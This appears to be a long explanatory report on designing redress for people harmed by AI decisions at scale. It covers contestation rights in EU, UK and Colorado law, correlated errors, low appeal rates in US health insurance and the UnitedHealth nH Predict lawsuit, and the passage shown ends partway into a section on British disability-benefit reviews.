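# Designing redress for people harmed by AI at mass scale

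## What redress is, and what changes when AI harms many people at once

Redress is everything done to put a wrong right for the person who suffered it, from the first complaint to the final outcome. Benefits offices reconsider their own refusals, tribunals hear appeals, and courts award damages. These channels developed around disputes that arrive one at a time. When an agency or company lets an AI system make its decisions, a single fault can wrong thousands of people in the same way in the same week, and these channels may miss most of them or take years to handle their cases.

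Contestation is the part of redress in which someone challenges a decision or outcome and a person with the power to change it looks again. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this "a credible second look". A remedy is what the harmed person gets: a reversed decision, money, a correction, an apology or a change to the system.

A small Canadian case includes all of these. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline then refused to honour the fare adjustment the chatbot had promised. Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2023. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the airline tried to blame the chatbot, which it called a "separate legal entity". In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The complaint and the tribunal's decision were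 the contestation, and the money was the remedy. Air Canada also updated the chatbot, which didn't help Moffatt but may have prevented the same harm to later customers.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sorts remedies by their effect on the harm: recourse halts it, repair returns the person to where they were before, reparation compensates them, and prevention acts before any harm occurs. Someone who loses a housing benefit by mistake and is then evicted may need all of the first three, because restarting the payments does not undo the eviction.

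### The channels, and whether there is a decision to appeal

The cheapest channel is usually internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it. A tribunal is a specialised body, outside that body's chain of command and less formal than a court, that can replace the decision with its own. An ombuds institution investigates complaints independently and free of charge, but it can usually only recommend a remedy. Courts can order one, but going to court takes time and involves legal fees. In a group claim, many people with the same grievance sue together, or one person or organisation sues for all of them. A compensation scheme pays everyone who meets its criteria without requiring each person to sue, sometimes using a tariff, which sets a fixed sum for each category of harm.

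Internal review and tribunals need a decision to reconsider, and much AI harm does not involve one. When a benefit is stopped or a job application is rejected, somebody has made a decision about a particular person, and that person can ask for a different answer, although a job applicant may have no right of appeal.

A sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image of a real person, is a harmful output rather than a decision the victim could appeal. The victim wants the image removed and may also want damages. In October 2023, AI-generated nude images of students circulated at Westfield High School in New Jersey. The families campaigned, and by May 2025 both the state and the US Congress had passed laws against such images. Pi and colleagues list no compensation for the students.

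People can also be harmed by relying on what a chatbot tells them. The US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its human helpline with a chatbot in May 2023 and withdrew the chatbot in June after it offered weight-loss tips. Its users had no decision to appeal either. Moffatt also had no decision to challenge until he asked for a refund and was turned down.

People with a decision to appeal can have weaker AI-specific rights than people without one. North Carolina lets a person depicted in realistic AI-made sexual imagery sue for damages and for an order destroying the image. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) found that, among the laws and policies it examined, none in force gives a benefits claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI played a part, to challenge that part or to have the error corrected. The claimant can still file an ordinary benefits appeal, but that covers only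 one file, and the fault may lie in the model.

### What scale changes

Suppose an agency's AI model reviews 1,000,000 benefit awards and stops 100,000 of them, 20,000 wrongly. The wrongly stopped awards lead to average losses of $5,000 each, or $100 million in total. If the model was right about the 900,000 awards it left alone, it was right 98% of the time, and the agency's managers may well be pleased with it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned that high overall accuracy can hide the people whom a system fails every time.

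The 20,000 errors are probably not random. If the model misclassifies irregular wages as undeclared income, it will stop the benefits of nearly everyone with irregular wages, and running it again will give the same result. This is correlated error, the same mistake repeated across many cases because one system or rule produced them all. Human offices can also produce it, for instance through a bad manual, though a second caseworker might disagree with the first. The measures in *Picking on the Same Person* apply equally to human decisions.

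Correlation can also occur across institutions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that if several employers or banks use one model, they can all reject the same person, so applying elsewhere protects that person far less than it seems to. Buying from different suppliers helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models make similar mistakes, more so when they come from the same company and when they are larger.

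Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out systematically, though Raghavan co-wrote one of the 2021 papers that warned of this risk. Their argument is mostly about hiring, where people can apply to many employers. The benefits claimant in the invented case has only one agency to apply to, so the dispute has little bearing on that case.

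Correlation has one advantage for redress. Properly investigating a single complaint can lead to the other 19,999 people, if someone looks for them.

The people affected may not know that AI was involved. A letter telling a claimant that their income was too high looks like any other letter, and they may assume the mistake was their own. Few governments have to tell them that AI was used. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that 18% had a framework requiring disclosure of government algorithmic systems. In Africa and the Caribbean, none did. More countries (43%) had frameworks covering redress, though many of these were non-binding, and 24% had a government initiative on redress.

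Each loss is also too small to justify a lawsuit of its own. At $300 an hour, seventeen hours of a lawyer's time costs more than the $5,000 at stake, even though the agency owes $100 million in total. Chatham House, a London research institute, observes that systems relying on individual complaints cope better with large harms to a few people than with harms to many. It argues for group complaints against a whole system alongside individual ones.

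Finally, it may be unclear whom to claim against. One firm trains the model, another builds it into a product and the agency uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of this chain may not know what risks it has taken on: suppliers withhold what they know, suppliers may not know either, and some risks appear only when the components are combined. The question of whom to claim against arose when job seekers alleged that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that the employers did the hiring. A court let the claim proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, and Pi and colleagues still list the case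 as unresolved.

### How often people get anything

The best available count suggests that compensation is rare. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied the responses to all 1,060 complete incidents submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run record of controversies involving AI and automation. They identified ten types of response by reading 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to label the whole set. The most common response, found in 541 incidents (51%), was a public statement by the responsible party, including denials. Compensation appeared in 65 incidents (6.13%). The payments they describe include €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over autocomplete suggestions, and $10.5 million from a background-check company and its subsidiary for inaccurate reports.

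Xiao and colleagues also report "remedy" in 15% of incidents, but their category includes fines and criminal charges, which pay victims nothing.

The 6.13% figure is safe to read as "seldom", but it is not accurate to two decimal places. The repository draws mainly on press reports, so it favours prominent cases and misses quiet settlements. It counts incidents rather than people, so one entry may concern a single entrepreneur and another a million customers. Some entries are controversies in which nobody had a loss to claim for. The labelling was also unreliable. When the researchers checked 20 incidents by hand for compensation, the model had labelled 16 correctly. They do not report whether the four errors were payments it missed or payments that were never made.

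In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed 962 incidents in a separate collection, the AI Incident Database, to see what such records are useful for. They argue that the database has fallen short as a tool for preventing technical failures, but that it shows how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after such failures.

Pi, Xiao and colleagues studied only cases where people fought back. They screened 87 candidates from the AI Incident Database, earlier research and the news, and kept 43, chosen for variety rather than at random. Their table records compensation in six of the 43 and restitution without money in one more. One of the six is doubtful, because their summary describes it, a wage claim against McDonald's, as ongoing. The table records 16 cases in which the institution abandoned the contested system or plan, more than twice the number that led to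 compensation or restitution. However, some of the 43 were protests against harms that had not happened yet, so there was nobody to compensate.

The institutions resisted in six ways. They denied responsibility, as Air Canada did, or denied or played down the harm. They argued that the claimant had no right to bring the challenge or had brought it in the wrong place. They defended the algorithm as better than human judgement, invoked trade secrets, and made small concessions slowly.

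Idaho used several of these against people who challenged the formula behind their Medicaid care budgets. They sued in 2012, and the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The claimants argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement requiring a new tool. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt because it still had not delivered the tool.

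The dispute over British A-level grades in August 2020 was resolved within days. An algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the school-leaving grades, students protested, and the government went back to the grades that teachers had assessed. Pi and colleagues attribute quick resolutions like this to harm that everyone could see, an obvious institution to blame and an easy alternative. The invented agency has no such alternative, so somebody has to work out which 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions were wrong.

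### Three aims that pull against each other

A good system of redress is accessible, fast and accurate. It is accessible if people can use it without a lawyer and without knowing that AI was involved. It is fast if people get their money back before the loss does further harm, such as eviction over unpaid rent. It is accurate if it seldom turns down people who were wronged or pays people who were not.

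If the agency learns of the fault and restarts all 100,000 awards at once, the 20,000 people who were entitled to theirs get their money within days, without having to apply. But the 80,000 who were not entitled are paid too, and if their awards were of similar size, the agency wrongly pays out $400 million to return $100 million. If it instead reviews every file, at three hours each, the work takes 300,000 hours, or two years for 100 reviewers. Waiting for appeals and examining those carefully would be quicker and cheaper, but people who don't appeal would get nothing.

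Courts face a similar problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that setting aside every decision a flawed system has made could overwhelm the agency and leave claimants unsure where they stand, including many the flaw didn't affect. In the invented case, that would put 900,000 unaffected awards back in doubt. The conflict eases if the agency can identify the affected files, because it can then review only those.

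Much of the evidence on how to strike this balance predates modern AI. It comes from tribunals reviewing human officials and from failures of much simpler software, such as Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Some of its lessons still apply. People who do not appeal because the letter confused them or because they could not afford help will behave much the same whether or not AI produced the letter, and reviewers will still have limited time. Lessons that depend on reconstructing the original decision are less reliable. A reviewer can ask an official for reasons or rerun a fixed formula, but a language model may give a different answer the second time, and the supplier may have replaced it since. Old figures on complaint numbers are probably the least reliable guide, because claimants can now use AI to write their complaints.

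## The right to contest a decision made by AI

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. The bank's software gives each applicant 100 points, adds 2 for every $100 of monthly income and subtracts 40 for each missed payment on file. Applicants need 140. The woman earns $3,000 a month and her credit file shows one missed payment, so she scores 100 + 60 − 40 = 120. But the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, whom the credit bureau has confused with her.

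If she can contest the refusal, someone with the power to change it will review it, remove the missed payment and reach the correct score of 160, and she will get the loan. Companies and legislators often offer people things that sound similar, but she could receive any of them and still not get the loan.

A bank might explain to a borrower that it refused her credit because of a missed payment, yet employ nobody to reconsider refusals. Federal law in the United States leaves borrowers in roughly this position. A lender must give its main reasons for refusing credit, and the borrower can dispute a wrong entry with the credit bureau, but the lender has no general duty to reconsider. The borrower might instead have a right to contest the refusal but receive no explanation. Not knowing that the missed payment counted against her, she might send in her payslips, and a reviewer who checked only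 those would confirm the refusal.

Human oversight before a decision also differs from the right to contest it. A loan officer might check every refusal before the letter goes out, but the officer would see the same incorrect information that the software used, and would not have heard from the applicant, the only person who knows it is wrong.

Computer scientists use "algorithmic recourse" to mean advice on what to change to get a different result, which is narrower than halting a harm. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) treats finding this advice as an optimisation problem. For a loan applicant, the software looks for the easiest change she is able to make that would raise her score to the threshold. If she can't undo a missed payment, the answer might be to earn another $1,000 a month, which is arithmetically correct but no use to her. Recourse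 takes the file, the scoring formula and the threshold as given, whereas someone who contests a decision can dispute all of them. The advice can also go out of date if the bank changes its formula before she gets her raise.

### What European law gives a refused borrower

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It bans solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The organisation normally has a month to tell them what it has done about their request.

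Article 22 leaves two large gaps in the right to contest. When a law authorises a solely automated decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include a right to contest. Benefits agencies often act under such laws, so a claimant's right may depend on what the national parliament wrote. Article 22 also does not cover decisions in which an employee took a real part, because those are not solely automated.

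In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice narrowed the second gap. A German woman could not get a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. On that view, she would have had nobody to claim against, because the bureau made no decision and the lender's decision was not solely automated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. A borrower can therefore contest the score with the bureau, though she may first have to show how heavily the lender relied on it.

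In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that he could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to his data, and that a complex formula would not be sufficient. Telling him how different data would have changed the result might be enough, so the kind of information used in algorithmic recourse could serve as a legal explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The court linked the explanation to the right to contest because a person can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

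The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to complain and a right to an explanation, but not a right to contest a decision. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to settle the complainant's case. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer, the organisation using the AI system, to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a human took part. But a borrower who gets an explanation from a bank still needs some other law to make the bank reconsider.

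It is unclear how many people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the EU kept this date when it revised the timetable in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Articles 85 and 86 are not in those sections, so on paper they now apply. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed sections.

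Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their designs later change significantly. Further copies of the same model get the same exemption. Read literally, this rule means that a bank that installed its scoring software in 2025 and does not change its design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

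The same reform slightly strengthened the complaints process. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can demand information and inspect premises after an Article 85 complaint about a system it supervises, such as one built into a very large online platform. Consumer organisations can now also bring collective actions under the AI Act (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Users of online platforms have appeal rights under another EU law.

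In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR easier for companies to use. This proposal was separate from the Omnibus on AI, which did not cover the GDPR.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions by solely automated means for most purposes, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention and let her contest the outcome. These safeguards also cover decisions that a statute authorises, so a British benefits claimant has a clearer right to contest than Article 22 guarantees to a claimant in the EU. The safeguards apply only to decisions made with no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that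 ministers can define further by regulation. The reviewer can be an employee of the organisation that made the decision.

### Colorado's replacement law

As of December 2026, Colorado has enacted a right to contest decisions made by AI, but the right is not yet in force. The state's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and that it will cover decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

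The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies where an AI output "materially influences" a decision about lending, housing, work, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. A loan refusal can therefore still be covered even if a loan officer signed it. Within 30 days of such a refusal, the bank must describe the decision and the AI system's role in plain language and explain the borrower's rights. The borrower can then have incorrect personal data corrected, though not a score or prediction, and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

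The definition of that review is unusually specific. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. In the loan example, this should mean that the reviewer looks at the credit file instead of just the score, which gives the borrower a decent chance of getting her 160 points.

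Benefits claimants would gain something close to the AI-specific right that *Between Niti and Nyaya* did not find in force in any jurisdiction it examined, but how much they would gain is uncertain. The act's duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor better than a state agency. The act also excludes fraud-prevention activities required by state or federal law, and an agency that uses a model to detect undeclared income could try to argue that this exclusion applies. Most health-care bodies covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act except as employers.

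A person whom the bank wrongly denies a review can't sue under the act, but can still bring existing claims, such as for discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix the violation first. For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

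California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, cover fewer decisions but offer people more when they apply. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that a business must let people opt out of automated decisions or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, subject to exceptions. The rules apply only when the system substantially replaces human decision-making. They exclude smaller businesses that handle little personal data and do not list public benefits among the decisions they cover.

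### Open standards, detailed rules and group challenges

The Colorado and European provisions differ in how much discretion they leave to the organisation whose decision is contested. This choice is central to *The Right to Contest AI*, in which Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They distinguished open standards from detailed rules, and purely procedural rights from those that also give the person a substantive entitlement.

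Article 22 of the GDPR is an open standard. It entitles a person to contest a decision but doesn't specify what the reviewer must examine or how the organisation should handle the challenge. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, by contrast, has detailed rules. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days, resolve it within two billing cycles and not try to collect the disputed sum until then. So customers know what to do, and clerks can apply the same steps to a very large number of disputes.

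When thousands of people have the same complaint, fixed deadlines and a fixed list of evidence seem a better starting point than a general standard, with some discretion for cases that don't fit. An organisation that designs its own appeal process has an obvious reason to design one that seldom costs it anything, and a borrower with a few thousand dollars at stake is unlikely to litigate over what "contest" means. Standards can, however, fit situations that the legislature did not foresee, and mortgage refusals and rejected job applications probably need different kinds of review.

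In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules on when human review is meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable. The law firm Seyfarth described human review under that draft as a staffed, documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that a revised draft published in October was still more prescriptive than the statute. According to the Chamber, the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits much of the statutory definition, including the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the machine's output. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

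The Chamber has a better point about proving influence. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume that an AI output influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would also cover a careful official who independently reaches the same answer as the software. That is true, but a company can rebut the presumption by showing that its staff independently reviewed substantial information. It makes sense to put the burden on the company because it has the records needed to show this and the borrower does not.

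Crenshaw also reports that the department intends to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Correlated errors may well be neither egregious nor intentional, since nobody at the credit bureau, for example, meant to mix up people with the same name.

The question of whether a person should challenge a decision alone or as part of a group predates modern AI. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined American benefits systems that ran on conventional software. Programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron argued that legal safeguards depended on a separation between making rules and deciding cases, which the software had removed. An agency has to consult the public when it makes a new rule, and has to give notice and a hearing when it decides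 a person's case. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code changes the policy for everybody without consultation, and the change is visible only as many individual decisions.

Citron therefore proposed safeguards at both levels. Systems should keep an audit trail showing which rules produced each decision, and hearing officers should explain how much they relied on the computer. Agencies should also open their code to outside scrutiny and test it before use. American courts decide how much procedure to require partly by weighing its value against its cost. Examining the code at a hearing seems too expensive when only one person's award is at stake, but Citron argued that courts should also count the value to everyone else affected by the same fault. For the invented agency with 20,000 wrongly stopped awards, a $50,000 expert report would cost ten times what one claimant lost, but only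 $2.50 for each person wronged.

Audit trails work less well for language models, because a model's written explanation of its output may not match the process that produced it.

Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right in addition to regulation of whole systems. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, put more weight on collective challenges. They write mainly about private AI companies, and argue that people need to be able to organise, that power over AI should be divided, and that challengers need information from independent sources. A group can pool money and expertise, and can notice a pattern that a system's design hides from individuals.

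The loan example suggests why individual and group challenges can't replace each other. Only the borrower knows that the missed payment isn't hers, and no group could have learned this from the bank's statistics. But she can't tell whether the bureau has mixed up 10,000 other people, because that requires comparing files, and a right to contest only her own case gives her no access to anyone else's.

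### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

One argument for appeals is that people accept decisions more readily if someone has heard their side. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* relies here on the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research on human authorities found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when they are treated with respect and given reasons they can understand.

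*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) is the most relevant of several experiments on automated decisions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues gave 267 participants a scenario in which a loan was refused or granted. They varied whether the stakes were high or low and whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations made people feel better informed, which also raised their overall view of fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This raises doubts about laws that remove the right to contest a decision if a human was involved in making it.

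*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an experiment that compared several ways of appealing social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved participants' views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. Many participants used their appeals to object to the system's purpose, its inconsistency or the use of automation at all, which reviewing a single decision doesn't address.

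The kind of review may matter more than whether one exists. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. An organisation will struggle to offer all three at mass scale.

These studies all predate 2025, and people who now use AI every day may judge it differently. They also measured opinions, mostly about situations where participants had nothing to lose. An appeal process could make people feel fairly treated while correcting very few errors, and a company that cared mainly about its reputation might accept that.

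### The argument that appeals protect people from mass harm

Legislators who answer mass AI harm with individual appeal rights are relying on an argument, though they seldom set it out. It has four premises:

1. People know that a decision wronged them.
2. They can appeal, and they do.
3. The reviewer reaches the right answer in time to help.
4. A successful appeal leads the organisation to correct the system.

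If all of these assumptions hold, individual rights are enough to protect people from mass harm. Each is an empirical claim, and passing a law doesn't make it true. A plain-language notice should help inform people, but someone has to check whether they read and understand it. Colorado's requirements for reviewers should make reviews more accurate if reviewers meet them despite heavy caseloads and don't habitually defer to the machine. None of the rights described above, on its own, requires an organisation that loses an appeal to look for other people with the same problem.

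Moderate failure rates compound across the steps to redress. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 20,000 people's benefits. If 80% of them realise the mistake, 80% of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed in time, 10,240 people get their benefits back, just over half. If each figure is 50%, only 2,500 do. These percentages are made up, and real ones could be higher or lower at any step.

If the agency reopens every affected decision after one successful appeal, that appeal could be enough to correct all 20,000. Knowledge, appeals and accurate review would then matter mainly for producing that first win. Appeals might also make the agency more careful in advance, if it expects to lose often enough for the losses to be a serious burden. But suppose it pays only the people who win and repairs the model only for future claimants. If half of people get through each of those three steps, the other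 17,500 still get nothing.

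## Why most harmed people never complain

The agency wrongly stopped the benefits of 20,000 people. Suppose half of them (10,000) learn that they can appeal, a tenth of those (1,000) do, and 60% of the appeals succeed. Then 600 people, or 3% of those wronged, get their benefits back.

The agency might respond by improving its reviews, since it controls those most directly. Raising the success rate to 90% would correct 900 cases. Doubling the number of people who appeal would correct 1,200 without any improvement in the reviews. If the agency itself reopened all 20,000 affected cases, it would restore 12,000 awards, even if reviewers still got only 60% of them right.

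Even perfect reviews could help at most 1,000 people in this example, because the other 19,000 never appeal. The percentages are invented, but an overall appeal rate of 5% is not unusually low. Appeal rates for American health insurance denials range from under 1% to about 12%, depending on the type of insurance and denial.

### The steps before an appeal

To get redress, a person has to notice the harm, find the body that can put it right, gather evidence, and decide whether to go on if the first answer is no. To challenge the system as well as her own result, she also has to learn that AI was involved.

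It can be hard for people to notice that they have been harmed. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup set its application software to reject older applicants, and the software turned away more than 200 qualified people. Each of them saw only their own rejection, which looked ordinary. One woman discovered the rule when she applied again with a more recent date of birth and got an interview.

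A claimant whose benefit is stopped can appeal without knowing that a model made the decision. But if she thinks a clerk made it, she is unlikely to argue that the model makes mistakes with irregular wages. Sometimes nobody outside the institution knows that it uses a model. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it from an academic paper in October 2018.

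Finding the right body to complain to takes some knowledge of the law. Someone misled by a chatbot might complain to the company, a consumer regulator, a data protection authority or a small-claims court, each of which handles only some complaints. Someone who picks the wrong one may miss the deadline for the right one. They also need evidence, which the other side often holds. Teachers in Houston who got poor ratings from an algorithm couldn't check them because the software company treated its method as a trade secret, so their union had to sue.

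*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2015) divides the costs of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what exists and whether you qualify. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control when officials inspect your life. The paper is about public programmes in general and was written well before agencies used language models, but an appeal imposes all three kinds of cost on someone who may have just lost her income.

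Money alone wouldn't explain a high drop-out rate. A claimant with a 60% chance of recovering $5,000 would gain $3,000 on average, which is worth many hours of paperwork. But she probably doesn't know her chances are that good, and a letter stating that her income was too high makes them seem poor. Moynihan and colleagues also argued that burdens are often political choices. An agency that keeps $5,000 whenever someone gives up has little financial reason to shorten the form.

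### Health insurance denials in the United States

American health insurers produce some of the best figures on how few people appeal. Many require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Some of these decisions involve AI, but the published figures don't separate them from the many that don't.

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, insurers denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance in 2024, or 7.7%. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures imply about 380,000 full or partial reversals and more than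 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

People with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appeal even less. Their insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network providers in 2024, and KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted roughly 263,000 appeals, about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, and people took only about 4% of those upheld denials to an outside reviewer. In a 2023 survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to an outside review, and most of the rest were unsure.

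The 0.3% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The denied claims are bills for treatment that has already happened. A quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as duplicate or incomplete claims, and a provider can often send in a new claim instead of appealing. A denied prior authorization is more likely to leave a patient without care, which may partly explain why people contest it more often.

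The most recent figures come from insurers' first reports under a new federal disclosure rule. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives these averages for the largest insurers, covering standard requests for care other than prescription drugs:

| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
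| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% |

The rule doesn't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so a 67% reversal rate could be based on a few hundred cases or many thousands.

A high reversal rate on appeal doesn't show that insurers get most denials wrong, because the people who appeal are a small and unusual group. In the 2024 Medicare Advantage figures, people appealed 11.5% of denials and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals made up 9.3% of all denials. The overall error rate also depends on how many unappealed denials were wrong. If none were, the overall rate is about 9%. If 20% were, it is 27%, and if they were wrong as often as appealed denials, it is 81%. Even the 9% may be too high, because it counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, and some appeals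 succeed because the doctor finally sends a missing document.

We can't determine *u* from the appeals. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, which would make *u* lower than the reversal rate, but very ill patients may be the least able to appeal. Measuring *u* requires reviewing a random sample of denials. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for one week of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but it still affects many people because insurers deny millions of requests a year.

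### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In the best-known lawsuit about AI and insurance, the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused the insurer UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict to override doctors while knowing that the tool had a 90% error rate. nH Predict compares a patient with a database of earlier patients and predicts how long she will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint also accused UnitedHealth of relying on the fact that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

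Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% in the complaint is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint puts the share of denials that were appealed at 0.2%. If both figures are right, appeals reversed 18 of every 10,000 denials, and neither figure measures how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were correct. The 0.2% is far below the 11.5% appeal rate that KFF found across Medicare Advantage.

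The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken was one of the few patients for whom somebody appealed. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) acknowledges appeals on his behalf and confirms that the company didn't cover the later care. The company denies liability and most of the allegations, including the 90% figure. It also asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the patients hadn't completed the appeals process, which few people finish.

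A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025 but kept two, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise that the law reads into contracts. The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and how the company rewarded or disciplined the staff who recommended care. The company can withhold the source code and underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled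 after it began using the tool and naviHealth, the company behind it, in 2019. A higher denial rate doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, but it gives the plaintiffs better evidence about the whole group than the reversal rate does.

By September 2026, almost three years after the complaint, no court had certified the case as a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts.

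### Compulsory internal review in Britain

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a long-term disability or illness. *Personal Independence Payment (2026)*, the official statistical release, counts 4 million recipients in England and Wales. Human assessors and officials make most of the decisions, so the lesson for AI is about how people respond to a refusal and to an extra stage of appeal.

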